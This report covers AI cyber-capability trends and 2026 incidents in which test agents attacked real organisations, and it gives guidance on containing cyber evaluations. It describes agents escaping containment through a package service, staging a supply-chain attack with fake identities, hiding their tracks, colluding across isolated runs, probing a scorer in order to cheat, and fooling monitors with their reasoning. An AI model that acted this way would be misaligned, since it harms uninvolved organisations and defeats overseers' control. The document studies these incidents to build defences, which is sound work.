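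The human times are uncertain too. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest, and it had only a few timings for the six longest tasks. The trend also uses few models, but this seems to matter less. Leaving out any one of the models before Mythos Preview changes the 4.7-month estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

Peters (2025) found a similar rate. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* applied METR's method to five cyber benchmarks and estimated that models' task horizons doubled about every five months. The best models at the time had a 50% horizon of six minutes. Peters's follow-up, *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025), noted that these evaluations had given each model only one attempt at each task.

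The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a later Lyptus Research study with ten professional security experts. The study found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had 50% horizons of about three hours with a budget of 2 million tokens. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, links to the data, which Lyptus published so others can check the fit. AISI used METR's results to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks.

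Because these estimates agree, a doubling time of roughly four to six months since 2024 is fairly credible for tests with small budgets. The agreement would be stronger evidence if the estimates came from four separate methods, but they all use human time to measure difficulty and fit much the same kind of curve.

Larger token budgets lengthen the estimated horizon and make it grow faster. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the estimated 80% horizon for frontier models rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The 14-hour estimate is longer than any task in the suite as AISI described it in May, so it depends on the fitted curve holding beyond the data. Older models gained less from the extra tokens, which made the trend over the past year about 60% steeper at the higher limit. With that difference, a horizon that doubled every four months at the lower limit would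 double every two and a half months at the higher one.

Progress on individual tasks is less smooth than any of these curves. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

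## When models act outside the limits of a test

In 2026, agents taking cyber tests for AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI attacked real organisations or tried to deceive real people, though nobody had asked them to. The models' classifiers were off, as is usual in capability tests, so only the test environment, the instructions and the models' own training could keep the agents away from real systems.

The agents reached the internet in different ways. AISI had granted access on purpose, Anthropic and its contractor had left it open by mistake, and OpenAI's agents broke out of an environment the company had meant to seal.

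### Access granted on purpose

AISI ran seven models 122 times in total to compare an existing range with a new one. Each agent had to attack a simulated network and retrieve a flag. AISI allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but didn't explain how they could use the internet.

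Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. In the most serious sequence, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software it relies on. The agent researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to pressure a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code.

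Some agents helped each other across separate runs. One posted public messages offering to collaborate on the challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind.

The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that harm had been narrowly avoided in several cases and that avoiding it had depended on people being vigilant.

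Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in 1 of its 35 runs (3%), and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. These rates are unreliable for comparing the models, because an agent's attempt is no longer independent once it finds another agent's accounts and instructions.

AISI's security team noticed the problem on the morning of 28 July, when general monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team stopped every run within an hour, but the activity had gone unnoticed for up to three days because nobody was watching the evaluation itself. No agent tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems, and none needed to, because they already had internet access. AISI had accepted that risk with earlier models and admitted that it had not reconsidered it quickly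 enough as capabilities advanced.

### Access left open by mistake

Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents across six of them. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that the first search had missed.

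All four incidents happened in CTF challenges built by one contractor, Irregular. Anthropic had told the agents in their prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they could reach the internet because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the setup. The prompts also set no limits on where an agent could look for the flag.

| Model | What happened to the task | What the agent did to real systems | How the run ended |
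| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 | The agent accidentally made its target unreachable | Took administrator control of another organisation's machine and read one person's information | It used up its token budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The agent couldn't find the flag, then came across a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one | Downloaded users' data and deleted an account | The company's service stopped responding |
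| Claude Mythos 5 | The agent decided to plant malicious software for a simulated user to install | Published the software on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages; 15 real systems ran it, and the agent entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | The target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's system | The agent recognised a real company and stopped |

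Opus 4.7 made the same mistake in four runs, and the table describes the most aggressive of them. In the three incidents disclosed in July, the agents used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, so a less capable model might have done similar damage.

By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the first three victim organisations, and neither had detected the activity. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. This is fairly reassuring, although it depends on Claude recognising misconduct by other Claude models.

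Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, compared with about one in 12 in AISI's test. But every agent in AISI's test had internet access, while Anthropic's total includes all runs in which the model *could* have obtained it. The low figure is therefore weak evidence of how a Claude model behaves once it has reached the internet.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the incidents as a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four independent model failures. The outlet had earlier reported breaches at three laboratories that involved a single vendor. A shared contractor explains how the same mistake could recur, but not why the agents kept going when they saw signs that their targets were real.

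### Isolation that failed

OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, in which an agent must exploit a particular flaw to capture a flag. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could get software packages from a shared internal service. From 8 July, they exploited previously unknown flaws in that service to reach the internet.

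Between 11 and 13 July, the models broke into Hugging Face using login details that its users had accidentally exposed online. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets, gained full control of at least one underlying machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took over a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal and used another company's service to store stolen login details.

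METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Together they achieved things that none could have done alone, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest.

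Fortune (2026) reported early on that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to understand the scoring program. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate valid flags, but they expected the scorer to reject any flag obtained without the intended vulnerability. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not implemented that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

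METR's account is more detailed and draws on about 1,300 transcripts that include the models' reasoning. It is also limited, because three researchers spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the material.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and attributed them to an autonomous AI system, but didn't know which model was behind it. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI received an alert on 19 July because agents were also attacking its infrastructure, and linked them to the Hugging Face breach the next day after finding Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored.

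OpenAI had received several earlier warnings:

- By 26 May, agents in training had reached the internet through the same package service, and around that time a team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and instances of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, responders traced an alert to ExploitGym but decided that they didn't need to stop the run.
- On 5 July, they found that agents had taken administrator control of the package service.

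OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, one day before agents got out again through a different flaw. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier incidents as warning signs that OpenAI missed and failed to act on. The criticism is fair, because OpenAI did not need to know about the last flaw to see that its agents were attacking the service meant to contain them.

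### Tasks the agents could not finish

Internet access made these incidents possible, but many of the agents looked for another route because they were stuck. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has solved in OpenAI's tests. Those 198 tasks make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other task. Agents were also more likely to use the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

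In Anthropic's cases, two agents had lost their targets and Opus 4.7 had spent most of its run attacking the right target without success. The Opus 4.6 checkpoint tried to abandon its task eight times, but the command for doing so didn't work. Anthropic later replayed the internal research model's run from the point where its target disappeared, but gave the model a way to end the task without penalty. The model gave up within four turns in every replay. A working way to quit would probably have prevented that incident, and it takes evaluators little effort to provide one.

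Broken tasks only partly explain why models overstep, because some agents in AISI's test did so even though they had the information needed to solve the task. Training may also contribute. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes earned rewards in training for probing their environment when the expected tools didn't work. In one training run that contributed to the internal model, this probing became more common over time.

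### What the agents believed

In July, Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of model alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend). It had told the models they were offline, and in their written reasoning they mostly treated the real targets as part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic withdrew that interpretation and said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what the models said.

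The new evidence came mainly from resampling, in which the researchers cut a transcript off at a chosen point, changed some of the information in it, and had the model continue many times to see whether its actions changed.

The results for Mythos 5 are the most troubling. When separate copies of the model were shown each piece of output from the incident in isolation, they judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly said so about only 1%. The researchers then replayed the incident, adding signs of a real system just before the model committed to publishing the malicious package. The share of replays in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the added signs. If the model had gone ahead only because it thought the target was fake, it should have done so less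 often when the signs were added.

When the output explicitly stated that the host was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never published the package by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated alternative. It also stopped in 90% of replays when the last thing it had read was a reminder of the task's scope, but in only 40% when it had taken three turns since the reminder. Anthropic suspects that the model continued partly out of momentum.

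When asked at various points during the attack, Opus 4.7 identified the company as real 89% of the time, but it also answered 75% of the time that it had permission to access the system. When the researchers asked who had given that permission, it always answered that it had none. In replays, it acted against the real company about 69% of the time, and evidence that the business was genuine made almost no difference. A notice forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and an explicit instruction from the operator cut it to zero.

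The actions of OpenAI's agents are harder to attribute to confusion, because METR found that they joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside the scope of their tasks. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn’t trying to break things". This is consistent with METR's finding, since an agent can recognise that it is exceeding its task without aiming to cause damage.

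AISI describes the results of its analysis as mixed. Its technical report, which Willison quotes on his blog, says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. The agent tried to make its earlier activity look harmless, which suggests that it expected someone to object, but it might have done the same if it thought the maintainer was a character in the exercise.

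### Judging intent

These cases suggest that a model's written reasoning is weak evidence of intent on its own. It can also mislead the software evaluators use to detect misconduct. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when given the model's reasoning, and about 50% without it. A model's answers to questions afterwards are also weak evidence. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers normally, and in 27% when the researchers described the answer as a private note.

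Resampling provides better evidence because it tests what the model's actions depend on. It also separates two beliefs that are easy to confuse. Mythos 5 claimed its targets were fake, whereas Opus 4.7 thought its target was real and that attacking it was allowed. Telling Opus 4.7 which systems were off limits would probably have stopped it, but telling it that it was on the real internet would have made little difference.

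A single good outcome can also mislead. In July, Anthropic approvingly noted that its internal research model had stopped once it identified its target as real. When the researchers replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have stopped within 200 actions about 68% of the time. But if it tended to continue each time, it might never have stopped.

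Anthropic's experiments also have limits. The replays kept the earlier part of each transcript, which was already harmful and may have encouraged the model to continue, and language models graded most of the results. Anthropic also investigated its own models, although its September conclusions were less flattering than its July ones. It has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation.

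An agent that downloads a company's user data does the same harm whether or not it believed the company was real. Intent still matters for predicting what the model will do next and for choosing a remedy. If the agent was honestly mistaken, accurate instructions should help a great deal, but they will help less if it tends to explain away anything that would keep it from capturing the flag.

### Testing for unrequested attacks in simulation

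Evaluators can study this behaviour more safely by making the out-of-scope targets part of the simulation. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra attempted simulated supply-chain attacks against open-source maintainers in independent evaluations. OpenAI describes these evaluations in Astra's system card (the safety report published with a model). Astra created fake identities and sometimes asked for permission, then continued without human approval.

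Socket criticises OpenAI for leaving these findings out of its launch announcement. OpenAI reports that in its own browsing and workplace tests, Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions. Both results can be true, because a model can behave well in an office task and badly in a cyber range where it is instructed to attack.

Anthropic built a simulated challenge that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1 and 31% for Claude Opus 5. In every harmful run, the model had correctly said that the environment, or at least the people in it, was fake. The main weakness of such tests is that a model that attacks only when it correctly detects a simulation would score badly but might be harmless outside it. Mythos 5,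 however, has already wrongly judged the real internet to be fake.

The rates also depend heavily on the set-up. Anthropic's figures are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce, because another AI system was trying to provoke misconduct. In preliminary experiments with ExploitGym, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise out-of-scope infrastructure could fall to less than 1% of its previous level when the model ran with the scaffold and standing instructions from OpenAI's Codex product.

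## Isolating and supervising the test environment

Telling an agent not to attack outside systems reduces the danger, but in Anthropic's replays a reminder of the task's scope lost much of its effect within three turns. Evaluators therefore need barriers that work whether or not the agent follows its instructions.

The main public guidance on building test environments is *Securing AI testing environments*, published on 12 November 2026 by the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency. It covers tests in which agents can execute code or use tools, credentials or networks, and tests with reduced model safeguards, so it applies to almost every cyber range. ASD recommends working out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools and access, limiting its permissions, rehearsing an emergency shutdown, and learning from incidents. The agency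 also warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

ASD has separate guidance on agents in ordinary use, issued jointly with the US agency CISA. According to Mondaq's summary, *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, organisations should assume for now that agents may behave unexpectedly, and should prioritise containing the risk over efficiency. That assumption is even more appropriate in a test that instructs the agent to attack.

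### Deciding what could go wrong

Evaluators begin with a threat model, which lists what the agent could reach, what harm it could do there, and what would stop it. For example, an agent might be assigned to attack a range of 12 machines from a machine that can also reach a service that supplies software packages and a server that collects the results. The threat model should treat both the service and the server as possible targets, because the agent might get to the internet through the package service or read the records of other runs on the results server.

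The test environment also needs to protect information. In April 2026, AISI described an experiment in which an agent in a sandbox on its research platform identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

The threat model should also record how strong each barrier is. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, a column by the chief executive of the software company Coder, describes a draft scale from 0 to 4. A barrier scores 1 if a program in the sandbox can ignore it, so an instruction in a prompt would score 1 at most. A barrier scores 2 if the program can't get past it but an operator could change the settings, and 3 if the operating system's kernel enforces it irreversibly. Structural barriers, which would presumably include having no network connection, score 4.

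Writing a threat model takes staff time, which is scarce when evaluators have only a short period before a model's release, but it doesn't make the test less realistic.

### Separating the machines

The next layer protects the evaluators' own systems, and other runs, from the agent. Evaluators usually build it from containers, virtual machines or both.

A container shares the host computer's kernel, the core of the operating system that controls memory, files and hardware. The kernel gives each container its own view of the files, programs and network, but a serious flaw in the kernel could expose the host and every container on it. A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware. Virtual machines on the same host still share its physical processor and memory, as well as the hypervisor, the software that keeps them apart. An agent that takes over a virtual machine's kernel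 still has to get past the hypervisor to reach the host.

Containers start faster and use less memory than virtual machines, so they suit large numbers of short puzzles. Evaluators can also run containers inside virtual machines. Help Net Security's *Breaking out* (2026) describes this arrangement in SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark that tests whether agents can break out of a container. An agent that succeeds is still inside a virtual machine.

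OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now contains models in research with three layers: sandboxes that restrict the models' privileges, virtual machines around those sandboxes, and network and cloud perimeters that cut the whole cluster off from the internet. If two barriers each failed independently in one run in 100, both would fail in only one run in 10,000. The benefit is much smaller if the same administrator password opens both.

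Extra layers of isolation can make a range less realistic. In Zero Energy, for example, AISI turned off some Windows protections because they worked badly with nested virtual machines. But a prompt telling the agent to stay inside the range can't replace those layers, because the prompt only affects the model, and a scanning program that the agent starts will contact every address it can reach.

### Limiting network access

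Running agents on isolated machines doesn't protect outsiders if the agents also have open internet access. According to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*, virtual machines isolated the agents from AISI's other systems in the July 2026 test but did not protect outside people and organisations.

The safest default is to block every connection and open only those that the test requires. The 499 signatories of an open letter, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, go further and want organisations to start by disconnecting models with offensive cyber capabilities from the internet, according to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026). For models that stay connected, they say the permitted actions should reflect how poorly anyone can predict a model's behaviour.

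Complete physical separation is expensive for a laboratory. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in Lowyat.NET's *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, said it would require stationing research teams at data centres around the world. A single range is easier to disconnect. If the scaffold runs outside the range, it can exchange text with the laboratory's model and pass commands to the agent's machine, so that machine needs no internet connection.

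Even a few exceptions to network isolation need careful testing. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI kept some connections for measurements, logging and authentication. It then had AI agents look for weaknesses in these services, and they found some in almost every one, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI has since fixed flaws, tightened its network restrictions and told the suppliers.

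### How to give an agent its tools

The strongest argument for internet access is that real attackers use it. Suppose an agent in a range has reached a server and needs a specialised program it doesn't have. A real attacker would search for one online, compare a few and download the best. The evaluators could let the agent do the same, give it offline copies of approved tools, or build a simulated internet.

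| Option | Realism | Risk to outsiders | What the test can measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Live internet | Highest, since the agent can search, download and sign up for services | High, since the agent can reach real systems and people | Finding tools and using them |
| Approved offline copy | Lower, since the evaluators have already made the selection | Low if the range has no outside connection | Using tools and choosing among those supplied |
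| Simulated internet | Between the two, depending on how much of the web the evaluators reproduce | Low if the range has no outside connection | Searching, choosing and using tools, and some out-of-scope behaviour |

An offline copy must contain the software packages themselves. In July, OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a package cache proxy, which stores copies of packages but can also fetch them from outside. An agent installing a program may not be able to tell such a proxy from an offline copy.

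The choice of tools also affects the score. Evaluators give the agent a hint if they supply only the program the attack needs, but if they leave that program out, the agent may fail for a reason that wouldn't stop an attacker. They can reduce both problems by supplying a broad collection of tools and recording every request for a missing one. Suppose 10 of 40 runs succeed, and 6 of the 30 failures end after the agent asks for a tool it can't get. The success rate with a complete collection could be from 25% to 40%, and the evaluators can narrow that range by adding the missing tools and repeating the six runs.

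A simulated internet takes more work. OpenAI built what it calls a vast set of indexed and cached web content for training, so that its models can use web pages without affecting outside systems. Stored pages are enough for reading documentation, but evaluators have to build anything that responds to the agent, such as a site where it can open an account or a simulated maintainer who answers its messages. The agent may also notice that the pages are old and act differently. But a simulated internet lets evaluators see whether the agent attacks simulated bystanders.

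A broad offline copy is the best choice for most tests of whether an agent can take over a network. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 runs without internet access, so a disconnected test can still reveal a very high level of skill. A simulated internet is worth the extra effort when the test measures whether the agent can find its own tools.

Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA* summarises a similar proposal by the commentator Ava Callegari. Evaluators would start with simulated networks and artificial targets, then allow connections to authorised destinations with decoy data. They would permit outside access only in exceptional cases, with a list of destinations and human approval for some actions. Callegari also warns that a closed environment can hide relevant capabilities. This is a fair objection to relying only on offline tests, but evaluators shouldn't put people who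 never agreed to take part at risk to get a more precise score.

### Permissions and credentials

If an agent gets past the network controls, the harm it can do depends on which passwords and keys it can reach. ASD advises evaluators to limit permissions and use short-lived credentials that they can quickly revoke. In the invented test, the agent's machine needs a key to send its results to the collection server. The key should let the machine add files to one folder but not read or change anything else, and it should expire within an hour. Software outside the range can renew the key during a long run.

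The main drawback is extra work. If a renewal fails, the run may break down after many hours, and the evaluators should record this as an infrastructure failure. The test stays just as realistic as long as the passwords planted in the range still work there. Those passwords should be newly created for the range so that they don't work anywhere else.

An incident that METR (2026) disclosed in August shows the value of limited permissions. In March, one of its researchers was running agents on a cloud machine that held an API key, a code that lets software use a model through an account. A fault in the researcher's web application silently switched off the login check, leaving the system exposed for several days. An outsider stole the key, which no instruction in the agents' prompts could have prevented. The researcher had no access to sensitive data or credentials, and the key belonged to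 METR's account for publicly available models. Losing a key to an unreleased model would have been much more serious.

### Watching the run

Live monitoring is meant to catch what the other layers miss. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that AISI's July test had no live monitoring. The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, responded to the incidents by calling for real-time oversight and clear response plans, because detection after the fact "will not be enough".

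CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* describes a new Anthropic classifier that monitors for aggressive attempts to probe or escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before harm occurs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had resumed outside cyber tests of unreleased models after pausing them for several weeks.

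According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, OpenAI tested its upgraded monitoring on a simulation of the July incident. The system could have raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents' first escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is weaker evidence than a new incident would provide, because OpenAI already knew what had happened. In a real incident in September, the monitors flagged a model's internet access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. That is fast for a human response, but an agent that issues a command every ten seconds could issue 108 commands in those 18 minutes. Automatic blocking is therefore essential for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending a message to a stranger.

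In an attack test, the monitor must allow an exploit against a machine in the range and block the same exploit against any other machine, so its rules need an exact list of targets. The monitor's mistakes also affect the score. If it wrongly stops one action in 1,000, and the errors are independent, a run of 500 actions has a 61% chance of finishing without interruption. Evaluators should count these stops separately from the agent's failures, and either repeat the run or resume it after a person has checked it.

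Asking the agent to report its own violations can't replace a monitor, since models that cheated in AISI's tests often didn't mention it in their reasoning.

### Stopping a test and handling an incident

ASD advises organisations to test their emergency shutdown procedures and make sure operators can isolate systems or stop testing. Besides ending the agent's loop, the operator needs to cut the network connections, revoke the credentials and freeze the machines, because programs the agent started may continue to run. Freezing the machines instead of deleting them preserves their memory and files as evidence for the investigation. In July, AISI stopped the runs and isolated the relevant machines, according to OpenAI.

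Evaluators should rehearse all of this with a harmless agent and measure how long it takes. They also need to decide who can stop a test without asking permission. GPT-6 Astra's median run at Zero Energy cost $429, so even a needless stop late in a run would cost little compared with an attack on a real company. Telling the agent to stop is a poor substitute because it may not read the message until a command finishes, and the message won't stop programs already running.

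The incident plan covers what happens once the test has stopped. It should specify who investigates, who contacts the affected people or organisations, and how they can check the evaluators' account. Preparing the plan costs little, but it has to be ready in advance because victims may not have noticed the attack.

The law may soon require some of these steps. ASPI's *Trump backs AI self-policing as Australia moves to mandate incident reports* (2026) says that Australia's government wants AI companies to report incidents involving rogue agents to both the affected organisation and ASD, and that it hoped to introduce legislation by the end of 2026. In October, ASPI's *Early Edition* (2026) reported that the US administration said it now required companies to immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for a legal duty to tell victims.

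### Review and AISI's October changes

In a review, evaluators compare what happened in a test with the threat model and correct whatever they got wrong. Reviews can start before anything goes wrong. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the internet, cross security boundaries or communicate with agents they should be isolated from. AISI also used frontier models to look for misconfigurations in its research platform, and described that exercise three weeks before its own incident. But that search would not have prevented the incident, because the agents used access that AISI had deliberately granted. AISI also had to reconsider the design of its tests.

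After the incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised three changes. In AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, it said that it had made all three and could resume most of its evaluation work:

- **Internet access:** AISI tightened its controls. The principle it had set out in August was that evaluators must justify access, rather than grant it by default.
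- **Monitoring:** AISI now monitors evaluations in real time. Its stated aim was to block out-of-scope actions as they happen.
- **Evaluation design:** AISI reassessed its tests and their environments. In August it had said that designers should assume a capable model may try to exceed its task, and should limit it in advance.

Several AISI teams worked on the changes with support from the NCSC. AISI called the changes the first phase of continuing work and said that "most" evaluation activity could resume. On 12 October, AISI said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it would help develop best practice that could later inform formal standards. It is not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

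The Zero Energy runs had internet access switched off, which is consistent with the new approach, but that range's router error shows that an offline environment still needs checking.

### When a contractor hosts the range

When a contractor hosts the range and a laboratory supplies the model, each may know only part of the set-up, as Anthropic's incidents showed. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* acknowledges that internet access in the contractor's environments was unintentional. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* describes a similar case involving OpenAI, in which the name of a fictional target matched a real website. The model attacked the real site, mistaking it for part of the exercise.

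Irregular traced its customers' disclosures to the same problem in one test scenario. It fixed the problem, notified those affected, and began work on improving set-up documents, sharing evidence and rechecking its environments. These repairs are sensible, but the laboratory also needs to check the environment before running its model there. A simple test is to use the agent's machine to try to reach a harmless outside server that the evaluators control. The attempt should fail if the range is offline. Both organisations should see the result, and the prompt should describe the network as tested.

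A workable division of responsibility would be:

| Task | Contractor | Laboratory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the run | Sets up the network and checks that target names don't belong to real organisations | Confirms the model version, safeguards and prompt |
| During the run | Watches traffic leaving the range | Watches the model's commands and reasoning |
| In an emergency | Disconnects and freezes the machines | Stops sending the model's replies |
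| Afterwards | Preserves the network records | Preserves the transcripts |

Each organisation can then stop the agent without waiting for the other. The contract should also name one of them to contact victims, so that neither assumes the other has done it, though the other must still raise the alarm.

SC Media's commentary recommends three further contract terms. The contractor would keep a dated record of each run, including the environment version, network rules, targets and safeguards. It would tell customers about any serious defect in an environment they had used, even if the defect was found during someone else's test. Customers could also ask which of their past runs the defect had affected. Keeping these records takes storage and staff time, but with a reliable record of which runs had internet access, Anthropic would have known where to look first when it searched its old transcripts.

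The laboratory also takes a risk by giving outsiders access to an unreleased model. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert's *Secure third party access to frontier AI* (2026), published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, sets out an access–risk matrix and security controls that could strengthen outside evaluators' access. Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps* says the report found that access varied enormously between companies and countries, with no agreed vocabulary or common framework. Until a common framework exists, laboratories and contractors will have to agree on the terms of access for each test. The signatories of the open letter want an international body to set containment standards, and want organisations to record and publish containment failures.

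## What a result says about attacks outside the sandbox

GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardened range, in all 12 of its runs. Anyone who concludes from this that the model could break into a real organisation also has to accept five premises:

- The organisation's network is no harder to attack than the range.
- The attacker can get a first foothold in it.
- The attacker can avoid the defenders or finish before they act.
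- The attacker can use the model without its safeguards.
- Someone wants to use it this way.

In a passage that Mathur quotes, AISI itself lists safeguards, initial access and detection as barriers between its test and a real attack.

The first three premises can differ between organisations, while the last two concern the attacker and the model. An invented example shows why the distinction matters. Suppose an attacker gets a foothold in half of the organisations it targets, could take over 60% of those networks if nobody interfered, and avoids being stopped by the defenders in 40% of those. It succeeds against 12% of its targets (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4). If the outcomes are independent and the attacker tries 30 organisations, it has about a 98% chance of succeeding against at least one (1 − 0.88³⁰). If there is also a 50% chance that safeguards stop the attacker from using the model at all, the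 chance of at least one success falls to 49%, and trying more organisations cannot raise it above 50%.

An attacker who doesn't mind which organisation they break into can make up for a low chance of success at each one by trying many, but they still need a usable model.

### A floor and a simulation

According to The Jakarta Post, AISI says its findings "should be read as a floor, not a ceiling", because better scaffolds, larger budgets or human help could improve the results. This suggests that the test understates the danger. But the models achieved those results in a simulation without a security team, which suggests that the test also overstates the danger in some respects.

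A model may be capable of more than it did at Zero Energy and still fail against a company whose security team is watching, because an attack's success depends on both the effort behind it and the strength of the network. AISI's floor is about what more effort could achieve against the same network, whereas adding a security team would change the network.

The model succeeded in all 12 runs, so its success rate has little room to rise. Extra effort would mostly make the attack faster or cheaper, or let the model solve a harder range.

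Human help is the largest unknown. Help Net Security notes that AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. An experienced operator could, for example, tell the agent to avoid noisy scans, which the agent had no reason to avoid at Zero Energy. AISI could measure how much an operator's help matters by adding a security team to the range and comparing runs with and without an operator.

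AISI has good reason to emphasise that its results are a lower bound. The Romanian outlet CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports that cyber capabilities advanced faster in 2026 than AISI had forecast, even though AISI kept raising its forecasts during the year. But those forecasts were about tests, so they don't show how quickly models are improving against active defenders.

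### Whether real networks resemble the range

Zero Energy differs from most company networks in ways that could make it harder or easier to attack. It has no cloud services, which AISI calls unusual today. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. Tests on systems built for ordinary use help show how much these differences matter.

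The best comparison with human attackers is *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), by Lin, Jones and colleagues. Ten professional testers and several AI agents looked for vulnerabilities in the same university network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers' own scaffold, ARTEMIS, runs several agents at once and checks their findings before submitting them. It found nine valid vulnerabilities, and 82% of its submissions were valid. ARTEMIS came second overall, behind one of the professionals, while existing scaffolds did worse than most of the professionals.

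A university network contains oddities that few range builders would think to include. One old server had a login page that modern browsers would not open. The human professionals gave up, but ARTEMIS got in from the command line. Most of the professionals found a serious flaw in a Windows machine that they could reach through a graphical remote-control tool, but ARTEMIS missed it because it was poor at using graphical interfaces.

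The study also gives a human benchmark on the same target, which AISI can't provide for a range that no person has solved. But participants earned points for finding and demonstrating separate vulnerabilities, so a high score didn't require taking over the network. The study also covered only one network, and its agents used 2025 models.

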